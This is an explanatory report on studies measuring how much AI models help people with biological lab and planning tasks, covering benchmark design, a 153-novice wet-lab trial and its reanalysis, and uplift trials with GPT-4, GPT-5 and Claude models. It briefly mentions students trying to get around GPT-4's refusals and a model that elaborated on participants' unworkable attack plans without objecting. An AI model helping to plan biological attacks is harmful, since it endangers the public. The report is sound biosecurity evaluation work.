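Both benchmarks have fixed criteria for a correct answer, which makes it hard to measure whether a model can improve on existing methods. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment that could measure this. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity startup, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5 on molecular cloning, a harmless and very common procedure in which scientists insert a piece of DNA into a carrier and have bacteria copy it. GPT-5 proposed changes to the procedure, scientists carried them out, and the best results went back to the model for the next round. The prompts were standardized, and people gave the model no scientific guidance.

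GPT-5 went through 44 variations over five rounds for the first stage of the procedure and made 13 proposals in a single round for the second. The best combination produced 79 times as many correct clones as the standard procedure from the same amount of DNA.

Picking the best of many results tends to exaggerate the gain, because the top result may be due to luck. This was a real risk here because the scientists measured each variation only once in the first screening. When they retested the eight best variations, many showed smaller effects. The final figure is more trustworthy because it comes from three independent repeats of the candidates that held up on retesting.

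The new mechanism that GPT-5 found, which OpenAI emphasizes, accounted for the smaller part of the improvement. The change that used this mechanism raised efficiency 2.6-fold on its own, while a simple change in how the scientists handled the bacteria raised it 36-fold. The mechanism appears to be real, because the gain disappeared when the scientists left out either of the two components the model had added. OpenAI does not expect the resulting method to compete with the standard one for most uses.

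A 79-fold gain in cloning efficiency does not make research 79 times faster, because cloning is only one part of a project. If cloning takes five days of a 100-day project, eliminating it would shorten the project by only 5%. The benefit could be larger where low efficiency is the main obstacle, as it can be when scientists need very large collections of DNA variants. OpenAI also chose a procedure with a clear measure of success and experiments that take only a day or two. A model would learn more slowly from experiments that take months.

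OpenAI also compared GPT-5's proposals only with the standard procedure, not with what the same scientists could have achieved on their own in the same number of rounds. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can find improvements to a real procedure when people carry out the work, but it does not estimate uplift. It also does not show how widely the ability extends. OpenAI later had GPT-5 direct experiments in an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, all the improvements came from making a single protein in a single system, and people still had to oversee the work. In a test of twelve other proteins, a common detection method picked up only six.

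### How the design of a test affects its meaning

In *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, Paskov, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw on their own evaluations to argue that how evaluators define, design, run, score and document a test materially changes what its results imply about risk. They consider agent tests promising but sensitive to interpretation, and worry that policymakers increasingly receive results without being told about these choices.

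The definition of an expert is one such choice. Liu and colleagues chose biologists who could program, and note that other kinds of expert would score differently. The resources evaluators allow during a test also matter. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, estimates that human participants in one biological design task had two to ten times the model's resources, which may have led Anthropic to underestimate the model. Scoring also involves choices, such as ABC-Bench's partial credit and BioSecBench-Function's treatment of refusals.

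Security concerns limit how much developers publish about these tests, as they do for private question sets. Liu and colleagues withhold the prompt for their most sensitive task. LatchBio offers a public sample of *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), its companion test on tracking pathogens, but restricts access to the full set.

A test can also fail because its marking is inaccurate. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it intends to drop one of SecureBio's agent tests, which also concerns the screening of DNA orders, from future system cards. It is increasingly concerned that the results are not "meaningful proxies" for whether the model's designs would work biologically. The automatic marking may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not function, so scores could understate or overstate the model's ability.

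SecureBio is more positive about the ABC-Bench task on the same subject. It suggests the task may be the benchmark's most relevant measure for biosecurity, because it demands creativity and the experts came closest to the models on it. Both views could be right, since a task can require an important skill even if the marking does not reliably recognize it. For the robot task, SecureBio could check the marking by running programs on harmless DNA. A similar check on hazardous designs could mean making the material that the safeguards are meant to keep out of reach. If Anthropic does not replace the test, its automated evaluations for known biological weapons will consist of VCT and two longer agent tasks in virology.

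## A randomized laboratory trial with 153 novices

Question sets and agent tasks test the model itself. To learn whether a model helps beginners do laboratory work, researchers have to compare how many succeed in a laboratory with and without one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes what was then the largest public trial of this kind. The research nonprofit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June 26 and August 22, 2025, with funding from the Frontier Model Forum and others.

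### How the trial worked

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in everything else, including talent and motivation, so a large difference in results is probably due to the LLMs. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, though half came from biological fields.

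The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. People in the LLM group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions. Software blocked their access to LLMs and to the AI summaries in search engines. Everyone took a four-hour course on using LLMs before the statistician assigned them to groups.

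The trial had five proxy tasks, all using harmless materials: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The three core tasks were growing cells, joining DNA and producing the virus, which together model the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose materials themselves. They could try as often as they liked. Unlike in a real project, they did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or use the product of one task in the next.

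Participants knew whether they had an LLM, but the scientists who judged their results did not. Two coordinators with no part in the assessment collected samples under code names and mixed the two groups' samples. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial and a detailed analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. This prevented them from picking a favorable comparison after seeing the results and presenting it as planned. After the trial ended, they lowered the standard for success on the virus task to match what their own staff could achieve with the materials supplied. They were still blind to the groups at that point, so the change is unlikely to have favored either one.

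### The main result and its uncertainty

The main outcome was success on all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs achieved it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second, where "risk" is the statistical term for the chance of any outcome, even a desired one.

Risk ratio = (4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.79

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so 0.79 means that people with LLMs succeeded 21% less often. This doesn't show that LLMs made novices worse, because the ratio would have been 1.18 if two more people in the LLM group had succeeded.

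Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Roughly, these are the true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true ratio. If the success rate without AI is 6.6%, a ratio of 0.24 would mean that LLMs cut it to 1.6%, and a ratio of 2.62 would mean that they raised it to 17%. The results are therefore compatible with LLMs seriously hindering novices or more than doubling their chances of success.

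A textbook approximation shows why the interval is so wide. It starts with the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm:

SE = √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65

Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.65), which is about 3.6, gives an interval of 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small numbers, which gives a slightly narrower interval. Nearly all of the standard error comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, whose denominators are the numbers of successes. The precision of the main result therefore depends on the nine successes, and the number of participants, 153, hardly affects it directly.

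Based on pilot work, Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks, many more than did. About 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting a gap of that size. In the internet group, they expected 53% to succeed at cell culture, and 55% did. But they expected 58.5% to succeed at joining DNA, and only 18% did, and they expected 42% to produce the virus, and only 12% did. With success this rare, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

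| Task | With LLMs | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Joining DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

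Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial, explains the low completion rate as the product of three separate chances, which is only part of the explanation. Multiplying the internet group's three success rates gives about 1.2%, or one person in 76, but five people succeeded. The same few people evidently tended to do well at everything, partly because the trial required participants to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus.

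### Cell culture and partial progress

The LLM group had its largest advantage over the internet group in growing cells. Fifty-three of the 77 people with LLMs succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 without. If LLMs made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favor would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded with LLMs and 40 of 64 without, and that difference was statistically significant. On average, the LLM group succeeded about six days sooner.

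The evidence for a benefit is weaker than these figures suggest. Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without making the cutoff stricter, and four independent tests of a useless tool would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time. They also used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit. Two-sided tests would have roughly doubled the probabilities. The trial does not establish a benefit for cell culture, but a modest one seems likely because the higher success rate, the time saved and the smaller number of attempts all point the same way.

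Counting only complete successes also ignores people who got most of the way, so Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. A larger share of the LLM group reached each step except the last one in joining DNA. The steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four. A group that gets more people started will therefore tend to stay ahead. A statistical model estimated the probability that LLMs helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

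Partial progress matters if, as Hong and colleagues suggest, people who get further would finish if given more time. An attacker might have longer than eight weeks. But the LLM group lost its lead at the last step of joining DNA, so faster progress does not always result in a finished product.

### The pooled estimate

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They chose this analysis after the fact because few participants had completed the individual tasks, and it therefore deserves less weight than the registered analysis. The model allows for differences in participants' skill and uses results from all the tasks to estimate the effect on each one. If a task has few successes, its estimated effect moves toward the average across tasks.

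For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that LLMs multiply the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Unlike a confidence interval, this means there is a 95% chance that the ratio lies within that range, if the model's assumptions are right. The estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5%. The upper limit matches the one in the main analysis only by coincidence, since the two intervals describe different quantities and were calculated differently.

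For all three core tasks together, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), even though the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is above 1 because the model uses results from the individual tasks, and the LLM group did slightly better on most of them. This is sensible if LLMs help about equally with different kinds of laboratory work, but less convincing if their help varies a lot, as the conversations between participants and LLMs suggest. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the LLMs often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for joining DNA. Active Site's best estimate of uplift for the average novice is 0.69 to 2.4, which matches this later model and not the registered analysis.

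The upper limit may be the most useful part of the pooled estimate. It makes an average effect above about 2.6-fold unlikely for mid-2025 models and users like these. Many people had been unwilling to assume this from test scores.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The laboratory result contrasts with the high VCT scores of the time and with a trial by Zhang and colleagues, in which novices working at a computer were 4.16 times as accurate with LLMs as with the internet alone. A common explanation for this contrast is tacit knowledge, or skill that is hard to put into words. Chan and colleagues still consider it a significant barrier for people without training. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) separates two questions: whether tacit knowledge is what limits people, and whether AI lowers that barrier.

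Some of what participants reported supports this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Hong and colleagues suggest that skills such as keeping cells free of contamination or seeing whether they are healthy may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Between weeks two and eight, participants with LLMs became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without LLMs became more convinced that the models would have helped.

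Revill and Jefferson argue that discussions of biological weapons programs often neglect tacit knowledge, but also that information and communications technology has made it less of a barrier. Online video is a plausible example, and both groups in the trial had access to it. If novices could already learn from YouTube much of what can be learned without a teacher, LLMs had less to add.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a SecureBio essay, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, that adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years of experience, and that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They accept that expert judgment is a real barrier but argue that the simplest route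 to misuse needs only basic skills.

Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are common because US institutions awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students compete each year in iGEM, an international engineering biology competition. These figures are weak evidence about someone working alone, since most of these students have teachers. The trial provides better evidence because nobody taught the participants. More than half of those without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, which fits Jia and colleagues' estimate for manual skills. However, they had a fully equipped laboratory, and far fewer managed to join DNA or produce the virus. The trial also used only harmless proxies, so it cannot show whether basic skills would be enough to cause serious harm.

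### The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which examines more closely why so few people in the LLM group succeeded at joining DNA. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks to work out where each person went wrong. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. This choice requires no manual skill, so an LLM should be able to help with it.

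Of the 77 people in the LLM group, 60 requested materials, and 56 of them chose correctly by the original trial's count. Only 12 then produced the right result. This seemed to show that most people knew what to do but lacked the manual skill to do it.

Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong pieces, including the four the original trial had already counted as wrong. Another four had used the right pieces with an unsuitable method, which left 29 people with an approach that could have worked.

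| Stage of the DNA task | People in the LLM group |
|---|---|
| Entered the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Counted as choosing correctly in the original trial | 56 |
| Used a workable approach in their last attempt | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 56 people who requested materials, 21% succeeded at the laboratory work. Among the 29 whose plans could have worked, 41% succeeded. This weakens the case that lack of manual skill explains the result, because about half of the 56 had a plan that would have failed however well they carried it out. It also matters for predicting the effect of newer models, because better advice can fix a bad plan much more easily than it can fix poor manual skill.

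Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the 41% is an upper estimate, because people who chose badly might also have failed at the laboratory work. People who chose well may have been more careful or more able in general. Of the 29 with a workable approach, 17 failed, so the laboratory work or something else about the task remained a serious obstacle. The recount also does not change the comparison between the groups, in which 16% of the LLM group and 18% of the internet group succeeded at joining DNA. These figures do not show how many people in the internet group had a workable plan.

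The models often gave incorrect advice, but they were not responsible for every bad plan. They also handled badly written questions poorly, and a novice may not know what information to provide. Hong and colleagues had suggested that novices might lack the background to recognize a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. The effects of poor advice and poor questions are hard to separate, since an expert might have gotten a correct answer from the same model.

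Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes that those of mid-2025 made, and that they handle poor questions much better. By a rough calculation, about 25 of the 77 people in the LLM group would have joined the DNA correctly if all 60 who requested materials had used a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded. That is 32%, compared with 18% of the internet group. This is close to a best case for one task, because it assumes that everyone would follow the better advice and that those who had chosen badly would be as good at the laboratory work as those who had chosen well. Accurate advice is a capability, and only a new trial can measure the uplift it produces. Rodriguez and colleagues think future trials with more advanced models could find a larger effect.

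### Smaller laboratory studies

The ten-person study at Los Alamos by Romero-Severson and colleagues shows how unstable the results of a small trial can be. The ratio fell from 3 on the first attempt to 1.33 after the second, when four of the five people with AI and three of the five without it had finished. Tests then confirmed the intended protein in the finished samples of three people with AI and two without, a ratio of 1.5. All three results favor AI, but even if AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one on the first attempt would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

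Experts helped volunteers in both groups when they got stuck, which makes these figures harder to interpret. If the group without AI needed more of this help, the study would underestimate what AI contributed. Some users also said the model's long answers slowed them down. In Active Site's study, by contrast, staff gave participants no technical help, so its results are a better guide to what a novice can do alone.

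Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should not try to achieve statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. They would rather record in detail where people get stuck and how they use the AI. The reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND supports part of this argument, since it used notebooks and conversations to find a problem that the success rates did not show. But detailed observation without a comparison group would not measure uplift.

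The UK AI Security Institute has also published laboratory findings in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Hong and colleagues describe these, the Los Alamos study and work by Anthropic as hands-on studies that were short, had ten or fewer participants, or both. Studies of that size can show that a novice can complete a task with AI, but they can't reliably estimate how much the AI contributed.

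### Low success rates, cost and delay

Active Site's core tasks were too hard, the opposite of the problem at Los Alamos. They show the drawback of Romero-Severson and colleagues' advice to choose tasks that almost nobody can complete unaided. Such tasks make a large effect easy to see, but a modest effect is almost impossible to detect unless the trial is very large. By the standard formula, a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 350 people per group, more than four times as many as Active Site had.

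More people succeed at easier intermediate steps, which makes comparisons more precise, but these steps are further from the outcome that matters. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing a procedure into parts that people can attempt even if they failed the previous part. Active Site partly did this by letting participants work on several tasks at once. But participants chose which tasks to spend time on, so a difference on one task could partly reflect those choices rather than help from LLMs.

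In lessons from the trial published by the research organization METR (2026), co-author Luca Righetti puts its cost at $1.9 million, between the estimated costs of two question sets, VCT ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). This comparison somewhat understates the relative cost of trials, because evaluators can rerun a question set on each new model for very little money. Righetti replies that models now surpass experts on most question sets within months, which shortens the sets' useful life. He considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money, since the trial took four people more than a year.

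Delay is a more serious problem. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but this trial took eight weeks, plus a long period of preparation. Righetti counts four new leading models released during the trial. Participants could use GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 once each came out, but only for the last two weeks or less. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the final session, and the reanalysis followed nine months later. Although the trial is good evidence about the models of mid-2025, it is therefore a poor guide to those of late 2026.

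The trial may also have underestimated how much the models of its time could help. Forty percent of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can be useful when an experiment goes wrong. A determined user with months to practice might also learn to get more help from a model. But neither the number of images participants uploaded nor how much they used LLMs predicted success at growing cells. Participants also had advantages that an attacker might lack, including a fully equipped laboratory and models without safety classifiers. Righetti says it is not yet known whether trials of this kind overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

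Righetti proposes to keep running question sets on every model and to run laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether the scores still predict anything. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly propose using large trials to identify where AI helps people, then turning those points into tests that researchers could repeat cheaply. Under either plan, a developer may release a model months before anyone measures its uplift. Righetti accepts this delay only where the developer can still tighten safeguards afterward, which rules out models that people have already downloaded. He also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because this can take months.

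Even a trial every six months would not measure how AI affects experts' work if it recruited only novices. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts. Experts are harder to recruit, and their success is harder to define because there may be no established procedure to compare their work with.

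## Trials that compare people with and without AI at a computer

Trials done entirely at a computer are cheaper and faster than laboratory trials, and they can use harder problems because nobody has to handle any materials. Zhang and colleagues, who came mainly from the AI data company Scale AI and from SecureBio, gave novices problems that evaluators normally use to test models. The novices could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4. These models were also available in the laboratory trial with 153 novices, so differences between models do little to explain why the two trials gave such different results.

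### Ten novices and 47 programmers

Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology worked through six question sets over two months. The sets included VCT, LAB-Bench and SecureBio's tests on molecular biology and human pathogens. Each person had LLMs for one question and only the internet for the next, so differences in talent between people cannot explain the result. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds who could program in Python did longer tasks, including ABC-Bench. They usually did one task each, either with LLMs or without.

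People in the LLM condition could consult several models and compare their answers. They could also request one long research report per hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web. People in the other condition used a version of Google search without AI summaries. Participants had up to 90 minutes for a VCT question and up to 13 hours for the longest task. Every half hour, they recorded their best answer so far and their confidence in it.

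Ten people is a small sample even if they answer many questions, and some participants had experience testing models or writing prompts, so the results may not hold for novices in general. Zhang and colleagues also could not rule out that some people used an LLM when they were not supposed to, although that would have made the measured benefit smaller.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

The main result is that novices with LLMs had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly that novices without them had (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), though it is described as 4.16 times the accuracy. Zhang and colleagues estimate that accuracy was about 5% without LLMs and just over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. The two ratios are close only because right answers were rare. If novices without LLMs had scored 50%, the same odds ratio would put novices with LLMs at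 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

The benefit was still large. On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without LLMs, little better than guessing, and 27.7% with them. On the human pathogen test, they went from 10.4% to 41.3%. LLMs helped on seven of the eight tests. The exception was a long virology task for which every participant received the key scientific paper, so there was less for a model to find. Nobody in either group scored any points on the part of ABC-Bench about screening DNA orders.

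Four of the tests had an expert baseline, and novices with LLMs beat it on three. They scored above the experts' 22.2% on VCT and 31.0% on the human pathogen test, but they scored lower on the molecular biology test, with 25.3% to the experts' 32.5%. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. Novices who had only the internet barely improved as they worked, but extra time might have helped people who knew the subject. The comparison therefore shows that a novice with an LLM can match an expert who has no AI and less time.

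### Why novices did worse than the models

On most of the tests, the best LLM working alone scored higher than the novices who were using LLMs.

| Test | Novices with LLMs | LLMs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

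Most of these novices scored lower than they would have by pasting each question into the best model and copying its reply. This is partly because they did not know which model would turn out to be best. On the human pathogen test, they did about as well as the average model. But they also seem to have rejected good answers. In their written comments, 83% of participants with LLMs mentioned checking what a model told them, and about half were unsure which model to believe when comparing answers. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

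Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model is right 50% of the time and a novice who sets its answer aside is right 5% of the time. A novice who rejects half of the model's answers, without being able to tell the good ones from the bad, will score 27.5%, compared with 50% for accepting them all. Checking an answer improves it only if the person checking can recognize a mistake, and these participants often could not. Even when they said they were 100% confident, those with LLMs were right only about 45% of the time, and those without LLMs about 35%.

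In the last row of the table, people seem to have added something of their own. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many fields, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that exchanges with a model are especially valuable on such open-ended problems. The evidence for this is weak, because the score of 27.8% corresponds to five right answers out of 18, and the researchers stopped using the test early after a few participants found its questions posted online.

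A trial of this kind therefore measures the users as well as the model. People who learn to trust models more, or to choose between them better, could gain more from the same models, so the measured uplift is probably too low for practiced users. More trust helps on a test where the model is much better than the user. In the laboratory trial, however, models often recommended the wrong pieces of DNA, and a more trusting novice would have followed that bad advice more often.

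### Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview

Some trials test people with scientific training, who have less to learn from a model than novices but are closer to being able to do harm. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported two trials with biologists who had PhDs or equivalent training but no background in biological weapons or defense against them. Both trials used a version of the model without safeguards, so refusals did not affect the results.

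In the first trial, participants had 16 working hours over three days to write a complete protocol for a difficult, already published virology procedure. Six people had only the internet, ten had the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols as an agent, without a human participant. Graders used a 96-point scale that included 18 critical points, and a mistake on any of these 18 would make the whole procedure fail.

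People with Mythos Preview earned about 64% of the available points on average, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, a difference Anthropic describes as significant. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and all but two had at least four critical failures. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same number as the best one written with Opus 4.6.

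| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The groups were small, so a difference of one or two failures between models is weak evidence that one is more helpful. In the table, people with Opus 4.6 did worse than people with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps by chance or perhaps because the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three. The improvement over the internet alone is larger and therefore more convincing, although one or two unusual people could easily sway the result of a comparison group of six.

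As with the novices, the model did about as well alone as it did with biologists. The agent's protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those that biologists wrote with the same model. A PhD in biology apparently added little on this task, at least for people who did not specialize in the procedure.

Anthropic had decided to consider the result notable if the group with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. A single failure is enough to ruin the procedure, but a group with that average could still produce some protocols with none. If each of the 18 points were equally likely to go wrong, independently of the others, about 15% of protocols would have no critical failures at an average of 1.8, and fewer than 1% would at the observed average of 4.3. Someone with a perfect protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic says is difficult for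 experts too.

The second trial was more open-ended. Ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological scenario, and several outside experts graded each plan independently. Anthropic would have considered even one plan notable if the model had much improved it and it was credible enough to carry out. The graders found no such plan, and the best plans still had technical gaps. The graders also noticed that when a participant started from an unworkable idea, the model sometimes elaborated on it without objecting.

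Anthropic reported no comparison group for this trial, so the graders had to judge the model's contribution from the plans. The result is therefore weak evidence about uplift, but it is better evidence about what these biologists could produce with the model's help, and they did not produce a viable plan. Specialists who tested the model in a separate red-teaming exercise consistently constructed largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concludes that the model multiplies the abilities people already have but does not replace expertise.

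### The inconclusive studies of 2024

The first controlled studies of this question came out in January 2024 and tested much weaker models. In RAND's study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of three played attackers and wrote a plan over seven weeks. The main comparison was between four teams with only the internet and eight that also had one of two unnamed LLMs. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9. Teams with an LLM averaged 3.30 and those without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.64). The experts judged none of the plans satisfactory.

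Twelve teams were too few to detect a modest effect. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. Individual teams differed by far more than that. Three more teams, with different backgrounds, also had an LLM and produced both the best plan and the worst. The team with the best plan was skilled at getting answers out of LLMs, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success mainly to its careful reading of scientific papers.

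Refusals also made the result harder to interpret. One of the LLMs refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to searching the internet, which made them very similar to the comparison teams. The study could not show whether the model lacked useful information or refused to provide it.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants answered five written tasks, and graders scored the answers on a 10-point scale without knowing which came from people who had GPT-4. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, although OpenAI notes that the result would have been significant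 if it had tested only total accuracy.

The study does not establish that experts benefit more than students, because the two groups used different models. The experts had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some time trying to get around its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. With 25 people in each condition, the study could also detect only very large effects.

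OpenAI noted that significance tests are designed mainly to prevent false alarms, but in a safety evaluation missing a real danger may be worse. This is a good reason not to treat "no significant difference" as "no difference", though it does not make a small, noisy gain a finding. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that both studies had too many limitations to be definitive and were more useful as guides to future research.

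Refusals seem to have been less of an obstacle by 2025. Almost 90% of the participants with LLMs in the study by Zhang and colleagues gave no sign in their comments of difficulty with safeguards. But people do not write down every problem they have, and a model may be less likely to refuse a test question than a request for help with an attack.

A more recent trial from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights also had people write plans. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited people with some relevant coursework but no completed degree in the field. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) One group planned with a model and another with only a search engine. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with it on the second. Experts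 sometimes rated the model's instructions as equal to a specialist's, but the researchers confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones. No group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement on the second day could have come partly from the extra time.

### Why written and laboratory results differ

Part of the gap between the odds ratio of 4.16 at a computer and the risk ratio of 0.79 in the laboratory comes from the way researchers express the results. At a computer, Zhang and colleagues found a gain of about 12 percentage points, from 5% to 17%. In the laboratory, the share of people who managed to grow cells rose from 55% to 69%, a gain of 14 points. The odds ratio for that gain is only about 1.8, because so many people succeeded without help. The real difference is in the harder laboratory tasks, where the LLM group did slightly worse at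 joining DNA and only six points better at producing the virus.

People answering written questions, like those in VCT, also don't have to notice or describe a problem themselves, so a novice can give the whole question to a model. The models of 2025 did badly with poorly written questions, so novices who score well on prepared questions may do worse when they have to write their own.

People without LLMs also have more ways to improve in a laboratory than on a written test. They can watch a video, try again and see whether the cells survive. Participants in the written tests got no feedback on whether their answers were right, and those without LLMs made almost no progress. The comparison groups also differed in background. Half of the laboratory participants came from biological fields, so they may have had less to gain from a model than people who had never studied biology.

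Physical work can hide a benefit even if the model's advice is excellent. As an invented example, suppose an LLM raises the share of people with a sound plan from 20% to 80%, but only 5% of those with a sound plan can carry it out. Success then rises from 1% to 4%. That is still a fourfold increase, but in groups of 77 it means about three successes instead of one, which could easily be luck. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the laboratory trial's upper limit of 2.62 makes a fourfold effect unlikely. The models were probably less useful in the laboratory, as well as harder to evaluate.

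Zhang and colleagues suggest that LLMs may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". Their results support the claim about expertise much better than the one about tacit knowledge, since nobody in their study handled equipment. They acknowledge that the effect on laboratory work remains an urgent open question.

### The missing laboratory trials with experts

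A literature review from mid-2026 found 11 trials that compared people with and without LLMs on biological tasks. None measured how much LLMs help experts in a wet lab, and this still appears to be unmeasured in December 2026. The November reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues covered only novices, and OpenAI's cloning experiment with GPT-5 had no group of scientists working without the model. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies on the role of laboratory skills and tacit knowledge, but does not say whether they will include experts.

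This omission is serious because experts need less help than novices to reach a dangerous level of ability. They can also ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer, so they may avoid some of the problems that held novices back. But they already know much of what a model could tell them. It is unclear from the written studies whether experts or novices gain more. OpenAI's experts gained more than its students, though the experts had a more cooperative model. Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most with subjects they knew least about, but one warned that this might only be because they could not spot its mistakes there.

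## How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 against its thresholds

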